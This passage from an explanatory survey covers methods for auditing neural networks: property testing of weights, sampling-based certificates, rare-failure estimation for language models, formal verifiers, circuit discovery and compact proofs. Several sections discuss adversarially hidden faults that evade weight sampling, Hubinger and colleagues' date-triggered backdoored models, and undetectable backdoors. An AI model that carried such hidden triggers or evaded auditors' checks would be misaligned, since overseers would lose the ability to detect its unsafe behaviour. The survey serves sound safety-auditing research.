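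The families differ only in the weights into the raising nodes. In the safe family, an independent fair coin toss sets each of these weights. In the unsafe family, an adversary secretly divides the input nodes into random pairs, and at each raising node, one coin toss per pair sets the weights for both members. Users send only inputs that set both members of one pair to 1 and all other input nodes to 0.

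On such an input, a raising node in the unsafe family receives 2 or −2 with equal probability. The ReLU rule turns −2 into 0, so the node's average value is 1. In the safe family, the two weights are both 1 a quarter of the time, so the average is 1/2. A lowering node averages 2 × (17/32)², or about 0.56, in both families. The output total therefore averages about −0.03n for a safe network and 0.22n for an unsafe one.

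When n is large, nearly every network in the safe family outputs 0 on every input, and nearly every network in the unsafe family outputs 1 on everything users send. No small edit repairs an unsafe network of this kind, because each of the n/2 pairs needs its own changes to a number of weights proportional to n. Yet the network almost always outputs 0 on a uniformly random input, because about half of the input's entries are 1, which gives each lowering node a value of about n/32, while the raising nodes average only on the order of √n.

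The weights of any single input look the same in both families. A tester can notice a difference only after reading weights from both members of a pair, and it has no information about which inputs are paired. If it reads weights from q inputs, the probability that it has read from both members of a given pair is at most (q/n)². There are n/2 pairs, so the expected number of complete pairs is at most q²/(2n), which stays below 1/3 until q reaches about 0.8√n. The same calculation explains the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday among 365 days. With 100 million inputs, the tester needs to read weights from about 8,000 of them, even if each read reveals all the weights of one input.

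Sampling user inputs does not help this tester, because only two of the n bits in each input are 1, and finding them takes on the order of n reads.

For larger k, the adversary hides groups of k inputs instead of pairs. At each raising node, coin tosses set the weights for k − 1 members of the group, and the last weight is 1 if an odd number of the others are 1 and −1 otherwise. Any k − 1 of these weights look like independent coin tosses, so the tester has to read all k. This brings the bound to about n^0.83 for groups of six and n^0.9 for groups of ten. However, the proof only covers ε below 0.39% for pairs, 0.05% for groups of six and 0.02% for groups of ten.

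The theorem models how users choose inputs better than it models what an auditor can do. Anyone who runs the unsafe network on one complete user request will almost certainly see it output 1. Czumaj and Sohler allow only bit-by-bit reading because they want testers that make fewer than n reads, and reading one complete input already takes n. The result therefore matters most for an auditor who inspects weights without access to real requests, such as before a model's release.

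### Testing inputs until a bound is proved

Sampling inputs requires no access to the weights and works for a network of any design. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that runs a network on random inputs until it can determine whether the failure rate is acceptable. The auditor chooses a distribution of inputs, a threshold for the failure rate, a margin above that threshold and a tolerated probability of error. PROVERO returns "yes" if the true rate is at or below the threshold and "no" if it is above the threshold plus the margin, and each answer is wrong with at most the tolerated probability. If the true rate falls within the margin, PROVERO may return either answer.

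The obvious method is to estimate the failure rate to within half the margin and compare it with the threshold. For a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1% and an error probability of 1%, this takes more than 55 million runs, even if the true rate is far from 10%. PROVERO first checks whether the rate is well below or well above the threshold, which takes few runs. If neither check succeeds, it repeats them closer to the threshold, so it needs the most runs only when the rate is very close to the threshold. It divides the tolerated error probability among the rounds so that the total stays within the limit. If the true rate is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 runs.

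Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to check whether small random changes to a picture rarely change the label given by 38 image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units. With a threshold of 0.01% and a margin of 0.1%, PROVERO needed about 80,000 runs per picture on average for the smaller networks, 687 times fewer than plain estimation. ERAN, a tool that tries to prove that no change within a given size alters the label, ran out of time on each of the five largest networks.

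This guarantee holds for any network, even one that a dishonest developer built, provided that the developer deploys the same network that the auditor tested. It covers only the distribution of inputs that the auditor sampled. It therefore does not cover inputs found by someone searching for a change that makes the classifier fail, and many such changes can exist even when the failure rate on the sampled distribution is below 0.1%.

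### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

By the 3/p rule, bounding a failure rate at one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. Developers' own evaluations have the same difficulty. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic prompts, loses precision when the behaviour is rare. Since 2025, several groups have looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs.

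Importance sampling is one way to estimate the probability of rare failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that nearly always gets a harmless answer can, very occasionally, get a harmful one. The researcher alters the model so that it fails more often, samples from the altered version, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's activations. The method estimates harmful-output probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

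In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights instead and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. In the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, counting the computation used to alter the model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, because checking the method takes many runs.

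An estimate of this kind can certify a lower limit on the true probability of failure, but not an upper limit. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in a million therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is at least one in 20 million. There is no comparable upper limit because the altered model may almost never produce the outputs through which the original usually fails, and the estimate will then nearly always be too low. Yang and colleagues monitor and correct for this, but their safeguards don't prove an upper limit.

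Eshra and colleagues vary the prompt instead of the model's random choices, without access to the model's internals. Their method, RARETRAP, keeps the prompts that drew the most severe responses, generates variations that draw responses at least as severe, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst thousandth. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses. The method works only for behaviours that vary by degree, such as response length. It also draws its prompts from an artificial distribution based on a second model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed considerably when they changed that distribution. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

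A third group, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), extrapolated from small test sets to larger ones in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability p that each test query elicits a harmful response and converted it into the score −ln(−ln p). If the extremes behave regularly, the highest score among n queries rises linearly with ln n. They fitted this line to the ten worst queries in a small test set and used it to predict the highest score in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

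### A fault that random inputs miss

Czumaj and Sohler also construct networks whose faults show up in a sample of weights but hardly ever on random inputs. In a version with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden nodes, 3,000 inputs feed 3,000 hidden nodes that raise the total, and another 6,000 inputs feed another 6,000 nodes that lower it. The first-layer weights on these connections are all 1, and the remaining inputs and nodes have no effect. If a of the 3,000 inputs and b of the 6,000 inputs are 1, the total is 3,000a − 6,000b, so the network outputs 1 whenever a is more than twice b.

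A random input has about 1,500 ones in the smaller group and 3,000 in the larger. The network outputs 1 only if b is below 1,500, which happens with probability at most e^(−375), or about 10^(−163). No feasible number of random trials would find such an input. But an input with ones throughout the smaller group and zeros elsewhere gives a total of 9 million, well above the 1.25 million at which the weight tester guarantees detection with ε = 0.1. If we enlarge the network in the same proportions, the number of random inputs needed grows exponentially, while the number of weights the tester reads stays the same.

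At 10,000 nodes a layer, the tester's sample would be the whole network, so the advantage is only theoretical. The difficulty also arises only with uniformly random inputs. If exactly one input is 1 and it belongs to the smaller group, the total is 3,000 and the network outputs 1. An auditor who tries ten inputs, each with a single 1 in a random place, has a 97% chance of finding the fault.

Sampling inputs can also catch what sampling weights misses. The weight tester accepts the network with one harmful node among 10,000, but a single run exposes the problem. An auditor who can sample both inputs and weights therefore has good reason to do so.

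### Are trained networks easier?

All the lower bounds assume that somebody designed the network to defeat the tester. Networks are not normally trained to do this, and training might rarely produce anything like secret pairs of inputs. Czumaj and Sohler mention one reason for hope, a training method called dropout that switches off a random part of the network at each step. A network trained this way has to work when parts are missing, so a random part may well resemble the whole. But dropout usually leaves at least half of the nodes in place, while a useful weight tester could inspect only a tiny share of them. Czumaj and Sohler's paper reports no measurements on trained networks.

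There is more evidence about inputs. For each picture, Baluta and colleagues measured how large random changes could be while almost never fooling the classifier, and compared that size with the smallest change a deliberate attack needed. The two sizes were strongly correlated, with average coefficients of 0.86 and 0.84 for two standard attacks, although the coefficient for one network was only 0.39. This suggests that failures in trained classifiers are not typically isolated points, because random sampling should reveal little about what an attacker would find if they were. The correlation helps an auditor rank networks by robustness, but it doesn't rule out an attack on any of them.

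The forecasts by Jones and colleagues support the same conclusion, since extrapolation would fail if the worst queries were unrelated to the less bad ones. When they measured probabilities by repeated sampling, many, but not all, of the extremes fell close to a straight line.

This evidence comes from networks in which nobody had deliberately hidden a fault. Hubinger and colleagues also used ordinary training methods to produce their date-triggered models, which showed no sign of the fault on prompts without the trigger. An auditor who assumes that trained networks are easier than the worst case therefore also assumes that the developer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

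## Proofs that read every weight

An auditor who has all of a network's weights, and enough time to work through them, does not need to assume that the developer is honest or that training left faults easy to find. The weights determine the network's output on every input, so they also determine whether a safety property holds. In the worst case, no known method can work out whether it holds in a reasonable time. But for small networks and narrow questions, programs now produce complete proofs, and an explanation of how a network works can make such a proof millions of times shorter.

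### Fifteen weights that encode a puzzle

Czumaj and Sohler proved that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer always outputs 0 is NP-hard. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others, for which computer scientists have found none in half a century of trying. The proof turns one of those other problems, PARTITION, into a network. PARTITION is the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

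For the list 1, 2, 3, which adds up to 6, the network has one input for each number, one extra input and three hidden nodes. A number goes in the first group if its input is 1 and in the second if its input is 0.

| Hidden node | Weight from "1" | Weight from "2" | Weight from "3" | Weight from extra input | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Second | −1/6 | −2/6 | −3/6 | 1/2 | −1 |
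| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |

When the extra input is 1, the first hidden node measures how far the first group exceeds half the sum, and the second measures how far it falls short. Either imbalance lowers the output total, while the third node always adds 1/6. If the first group is {1, 2}, the groups balance, the total is 1/6 and the network outputs class 1. If the first group is {1}, the second node equals 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, the total is −1/6 and the network outputs class 0. When the extra input is 0, nothing raises the total, so the output is class 0. The network therefore outputs class 1 exactly when its input describes an even split.

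The list 1, 2, 5 has no even split. The closest attempt puts 3 against 5, which misses half the sum by 1/8 of the total, and this exactly cancels the 1/8 that the third node now adds. That network outputs 0 on all 16 inputs. (The construction needs a list with an even sum, but a list with an odd sum has no even split anyway.)

Each of these networks has 15 weights. A list of 100 numbers gives a network of 306 weights, which a person can read in a few minutes, but there are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide the list into two groups. A method that could always quickly determine whether such a network ever outputs 1 would also solve PARTITION quickly.

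NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual networks are easy. PARTITION is easy when the numbers are small, because a program can list every possible sum. The hard cases need numbers, and therefore weights, with many digits. But Czumaj and Sohler's proof is only one of several, and they point out that similar proofs exist for related kinds of network.

### Which circuits a program can find

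An auditor might try to avoid this difficulty by finding the small part of the network that produces a behaviour and checking only that part. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find such parts in multi-layer perceptrons, networks of fully connected layers of neurons. Large language models contain blocks of this type.

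A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the network when everything else is removed. The complete network is always sufficient, so the task is to find a circuit below a given size. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the circuit and one of the network, but finding a circuit to check may take an exponential search. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the check itself must cover all of those inputs, and the problem is in a harder class called Σ₂ᵖ. A program can efficiently translate the single-input problem into a satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist, but an efficient translation is unlikely to exist for the all-inputs problem.

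| Task | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete, but feasible for a small set | coNP-hard, but feasible for a small set and few inputs |
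| Find a sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Fast | Open |
| Find neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Fast | Open |

The first three tasks remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that get within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, fast methods that get within any chosen percentage of it, and several kinds of fast methods that may occasionally fail. All these results rest on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Finding a small sufficient circuit also remains hard for networks with few layers, few inputs and small weights.

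The task with one breaking point is easy because the circuit needs only one neuron whose removal breaks it. The complete network reproduces its own output, and an empty circuit normally does not. If a program removes the neurons one at a time in any order, the circuit must at some step go from working to broken. Binary search finds such a step by testing the halfway point, keeping whichever half starts with a working circuit and ends with a broken one, and repeating. A network of a million neurons needs about 20 tests. The search yields a working circuit and identifies one neuron it needs, but any number of its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal.

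Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain why automated circuit discovery often disappoints. A program by Conmy and colleagues tests components one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the behaviour. It runs fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts, and why they may match the network on test data but diverge from it elsewhere. Training could in principle produce networks whose circuits are easier to find than in the worst case, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this.

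### How a verifier works

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of bad outputs. It tries either to prove that no input in the set leads to a bad output or to find one that does. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It won the field's annual competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It combines two techniques, bound propagation and branch and bound, and a network with two hidden nodes can illustrate both.

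The network has one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1. Its hidden nodes compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), and its output is the first minus twice the second. The auditor wants a proof that the output never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the verifier is not given this value.

The simplest approach computes a range of possible values for each node, layer by layer. The first node lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at most 1. This bound is too weak, because it combines the first node's value at x = 1 with a value of the second node that occurs only when x is 0.5 or less.

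Bound propagation keeps the connection with x by enclosing each node between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below the line a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − 2a(x − 0.5). With a = 0 this again gives a limit of 1, but with a = 1/4 the terms in x cancel, leaving a limit of 0.75. The verifier automatically adjusts slopes such as a to get the tightest limit, and these slopes are the α in its name.

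Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the verifier branches, or splits the problem into two cases at one node. If x is negative, the first node is 0 and the output cannot be positive. If x is zero or more, the first node equals x exactly, and a = 1/2 gives the limit x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both limits are below 0.6, which completes the proof. The β in the name refers to a second set of adjustable numbers, which the verifier uses to include conditions such as "this node is on" when it calculates the limits.

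A verifier never has to branch on a node that stays on or stays off across the whole input region, because such a node is already linear there. With k undecided nodes there may be 2^k cases, or about a billion for k = 30, and this exponential growth reflects the problem's NP-hardness. Much of the field's progress has come from avoiding cases. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a case that are already proved safe. On networks used to show that a controlled machine settles into a stable state, it reduced both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

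In principle, the finished proof has zero probability of error. It covers infinitely many inputs and holds even if the developer is dishonest, provided the developer runs the weights the verifier read.

### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for a set of related problems can total at most six hours, for example 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. Most teams ran their programs on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, which is modest by the standards of AI developers.

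The typical property is local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of one particular picture by at most a small amount ε does not change the network's label for it. Some properties are closer to what an engineer would call safety, such as those for the ACAS Xu networks. These networks, with 300 hidden neurons each, advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and the properties specify which advice they must or must not give in certain situations. Other networks in the competition classify small photographs, and the largest familiar one is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because when the input region is small enough, almost every neuron stays either on or off throughout it. Today's largest language models have thousands of times more weights than VGG-16, and users can type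 anything into them. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. For larger networks, NNV, one of the competing programs, uses a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Verifiers can also be wrong. A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a program gains points on average only if more than 93.75% of its answers are right. The organisers usually do not know the true answer. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. If it doesn't, the organisers accept the other program's claim of a proof, so a false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample.

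Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so a network that was proved safe may still narrowly violate the property when it runs. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules so that a counterexample refutes a proof only if its input and its output, as computed by one fixed piece of software, both satisfy the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on how that software works. An auditor can largely avoid the problem by requiring a proof that the network satisfies the property with some margin.

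### Fixing the states of neurons instead of the pixels

A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many inputs, but possibly none that a user will ever supply. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. No picture from the test set fell within the regions around the reference pictures, even with ε = 0.2, the largest value used in the competition.

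Geng and colleagues describe a set of inputs by the ReLU neurons they switch on or off. Each neuron is marked "on" or "off", or left unspecified. If nearly all training pictures of a zero switch a neuron on, the initial description of zeros marks it as "on". The verifier then tries to prove that the network labels every input with this pattern as a zero. A weaker version of the claim covers only inputs that also lie near a reference picture. The verifier does not need to branch on neurons marked "on" or "off", because their states are already known.

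They wanted to know how many neurons the description must include for the proof to succeed. Their most careful method starts with the full description and drops one neuron at a time, calling the verifier after each drop and putting the neuron back if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. Dropping a neuron makes the claim stronger, since more inputs then fit the description.

For a network of 128 neurons that classifies breast tumours, the description of one class shrank from 102 neurons to 31, and the share of unseen test cases it covered rose from 81% to 95%. For an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons, the description of the digit zero shrank from 751 neurons to 480, and its coverage of test pictures rose from 72% to 99%. Shrinking it this far took 751 calls to the verifier. A faster method, which drops random groups of neurons, needed 33 calls and ended with 532 neurons and 93%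 coverage.

The other 544 neurons in the MNIST network still affect its output, and the verifier has to read all their weights. The proof succeeds whatever state those neurons are in. It doesn't show that the label is right, because a picture of something else may produce the same pattern. Geng and colleagues could only estimate which neurons matter in VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, because no verifier could handle the proof.

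### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

α,β-CROWN treats every network in the same way, whatever the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a particular network would make a proof about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

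An attention layer takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. Gross and colleagues studied one of the transformers and found that it gives larger numbers more weight and then copies the number with the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the average. Measurements on the other 150 transformers fitted this explanation.

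Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network gives a certificate for that network, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A mistaken explanation of how the network works can lower the certified accuracy but cannot make the certificate false, because the program assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

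Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of writing such a program, among them the following.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Run it on sequences with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |
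| Also use the cheapest approximation of the attention weights | 2.1 × 10^6 | 31.6% |

The first method tests all 64^4, or 16.8 million, sequences and uses no understanding of how the network works. The second relies on the fact that attention takes an average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. This makes it about 4 million times shorter and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points.

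The third method also uses the finding that the attention weights rise steadily with the size of a number and hardly depend on the last number in the sequence. The program can then replace every number well below the largest with the most harmful of them. This replacement lowers the accuracy that the program can certify, but the averaging trick recovers some of the loss. When two terms of a sum depend on the same quantity, a program that finds each term's worst case separately may use a different value of that quantity for each. The trick moves the average part of one term into the other, so that this error can affect only a small remainder. It doubles the certified accuracy and adds almost no computation.

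A certified accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the possible sequences without a guarantee. That is good enough for a claim about average performance, but a safety property stating that something never happens would require 100%, and only the first method comes close to the true accuracy. The shorter proofs still give some information about individual cases, since they count sequences on which the network must be right.

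The most serious obstacle was that small errors accumulate. The table of attention weights comes from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the product well because the product's main component is about 620 times larger than the next. But a short proof has to avoid computing the full product. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the certified accuracy fell to almost nothing. Similarly, a hundred errors of equal size and random sign typically add up to about ten times one error, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for a hundred times. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation of such errors in a neural network often has no short explanation, in which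 case the problem would get worse with every layer.

They also found that, among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate explanation certified a higher accuracy. Other researchers have therefore used compact proofs to judge explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four methods of interpreting networks and consider compact proofs especially promising, because explanations that are both accurate and simple produce better proofs. They cite two follow-ups, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). Wu et al. noticed that two published explanations of the same network both looked valid but contradicted each other, the kind of dispute a proof could help settle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list as an open problem how to get informative bounds for much larger networks, particularly ones that store many features in overlapping combinations.

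### Circuits that match the network over a whole region

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may stop matching the network just outside the sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to rule this out. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a set of pictures. They hold the neurons outside the circuit at constant values, often zero.

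A verifier examines one network at a time, but this claim compares two, so Hadad and colleagues combine them into one. Their "siamese encoding" feeds the same input to the complete network and to a copy that contains only the circuit. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance.

A second version replaces the constants with values from the complete network, because a neuron may never be zero in normal use, and a circuit that works with zeros may fail with realistic values. The complete network and the copy receive separate inputs. The copy's circuit processes a fixed reference input, while its other neurons take the values they have in the complete network, whose input can be anything in the region. The circuit is patching-robust if the copy's output stays within the tolerance for every input in the region.

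#### Four meanings of "minimal"

A circuit is easier to understand if it has no unnecessary parts, but "unnecessary" can be defined in several ways. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four definitions with a toy network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ and 0, and the output is their sum modulo 2. The matching pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

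All six components together form a quasi-minimal circuit, because removing the first one breaks it, although the last does nothing. The first three form a locally minimal circuit, because removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves a working circuit, since they cancel each other. The second and fourth form a subset-minimal circuit, because no smaller selection from this pair works. The first component alone is a cardinally minimal circuit, because no working circuit has fewer components.

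Stronger kinds of minimal circuit take more work to find. For a network of N components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log N calls to the verifier, and finding a locally minimal one may take on the order of N². Subset-minimality is normally harder still because there are so many combinations to try, but Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the components is enough if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks this property, since adding the second component to the first breaks the circuit. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees this property, provided that the region for the outside neurons contains the region for the inputs and that the values of different neurons can be combined freely.

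Blocking sets help identify the smallest working circuit. A blocking set is a group of components of which every working circuit must contain at least one. The smallest selection that includes a member of each blocking set therefore gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some of the experiments, the single-pass method found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

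#### Results against sampling

Hadad and colleagues ran the same search twice on four image networks, once checking each removal on sampled inputs and once with α,β-CROWN. Three of the networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). The components considered for removal were single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns, in the other three.

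| Network | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Size, sampled and proved | Time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with the verifier held over the whole region, because the search removed a component only when the verifier confirmed that the circuit would still hold. For every network, more than half of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region, and adding between one and three components on average repaired them. The results for patching were similar, with between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the outside neurons to zero or average values still holding when those neurons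 could take any realistic value. The proved circuits took up to 90 minutes each.

The auditor must still read the complete network to obtain these certificates. The verifier has to analyse the network and the copy together, which is more work than checking a safety property of the network directly. In return, the auditor gets a small circuit that can stand in for the network throughout the region, with an error no larger than a known tolerance. If the circuit's output stays clear of a dangerous threshold by more than that tolerance, the network's output does not cross the threshold either. The certificate guarantees nothing outside the region, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models. Statistical certificates, which rest on a sample of interventions, need much less computation but do not provide a guarantee for every input.

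All of these methods also require somebody to write down the property before the verifier can look for violations. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for some networks, even the complete weights do not reveal whether the builder kept a secret way to exploit the network.

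## Certifying claims about circuits by intervention

No verifier can yet handle a large language model, but an auditor can change some of the model's internal activations, run it on sampled prompts, and count how often the output changes as a claim predicts. The number of these interventions needed to certify a claim depends on the claim. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, published in November 2026, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and three colleagues derive the minimum number and test their theory on language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. Some of their certificates took 32 interventions and others took more than 300,000.

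### Moving an answer from one prompt to another

Most of the team's claims about language models concern attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each take a separate weighted average over the text. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

One task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". In a second prompt, Anna gives the ball instead, so the right answer is "Tom". The auditor runs the model on both prompts, then reruns it on the first, replacing the outputs of a few chosen heads at the last word with their outputs from the second. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "Tom" to "Anna". A set's success rate is the share of prompt pairs on which the intervention succeeds. A set carries the answer if its success rate is above a threshold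 such as 90%, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest such set.

Hadad and colleagues tested circuits more strictly by holding everything outside them at fixed values. Here the other heads keep working normally, so a high success rate shows that the chosen heads carry the answer at the last word, but not that they could do the task alone.

### A stake that grows with the evidence

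Suppose an auditor tests one set of heads on one prompt pair after another, hoping to certify that the set's success rate is above 90%. If the auditor checks the running average after every trial and stops once it looks high enough, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is not valid. Its error bound applies to a number of trials fixed in advance, and each extra check is another chance to be misled. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this problem for the score of a single, already proposed circuit. It uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals constructed so that, with 95% probability, every interval contains the true score, however often the auditor checks.

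The sharper of Asiaee's two methods, like the team's certificates, treats the trials as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or one half. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.95/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the bets are fair. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore certify the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, and the probability α of a false certificate is at most 5%.

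If the true success rate is 95%, the logarithm of the stake rises by an average of 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0167 per trial. It has to rise by ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, even the best choice of multipliers raises the logarithm by an average of only 0.00057 per trial, and the auditor needs about 5,200 trials.

| True success rate | Minimum average number of trials to certify "above 90%" at α = 0.05 |
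|---|---|
| 100% | 28 |
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 180 |
| 92% | 1,260 |
| 91% | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 |
| 90.1% | 538,000 |

These are lower bounds on the average number of trials for any certificate that is sure to succeed. Real certificates need more trials because the auditor does not know the true rate when choosing the bets and usually has several candidate sets. In one experiment with 42 candidates, the best of which had a success rate of 91%, the team's certificate took a median of 22,500 trials.

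### The nearest mechanism that would refute the claim

The growth rate of 0.0167 is an example of the quantity that the team calls D*. They use the word mechanism for the rule by which a system's state produces its next state. Call any mechanism under which the claim is false a rival. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, measures how quickly an experiment tells the true mechanism from a rival: it is the average amount by which one trial raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth. D* is this rate for the rival that is hardest to tell apart, when the auditor divides the trials among the available experiments in the best possible way:

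D* = max over w of [ min over rivals θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL(P(a, θ), P(a, θ′)) ]

Here θ is the true mechanism, w(a) is the share of trials that the auditor gives to experiment a, and P(a, θ) is the probability distribution of that experiment's outcomes under θ. Strictly, the minimum is a limit, because there may be no closest rival. The worked example has only one experiment, and the nearest rival is a network in which the set succeeds exactly 90% of the time.

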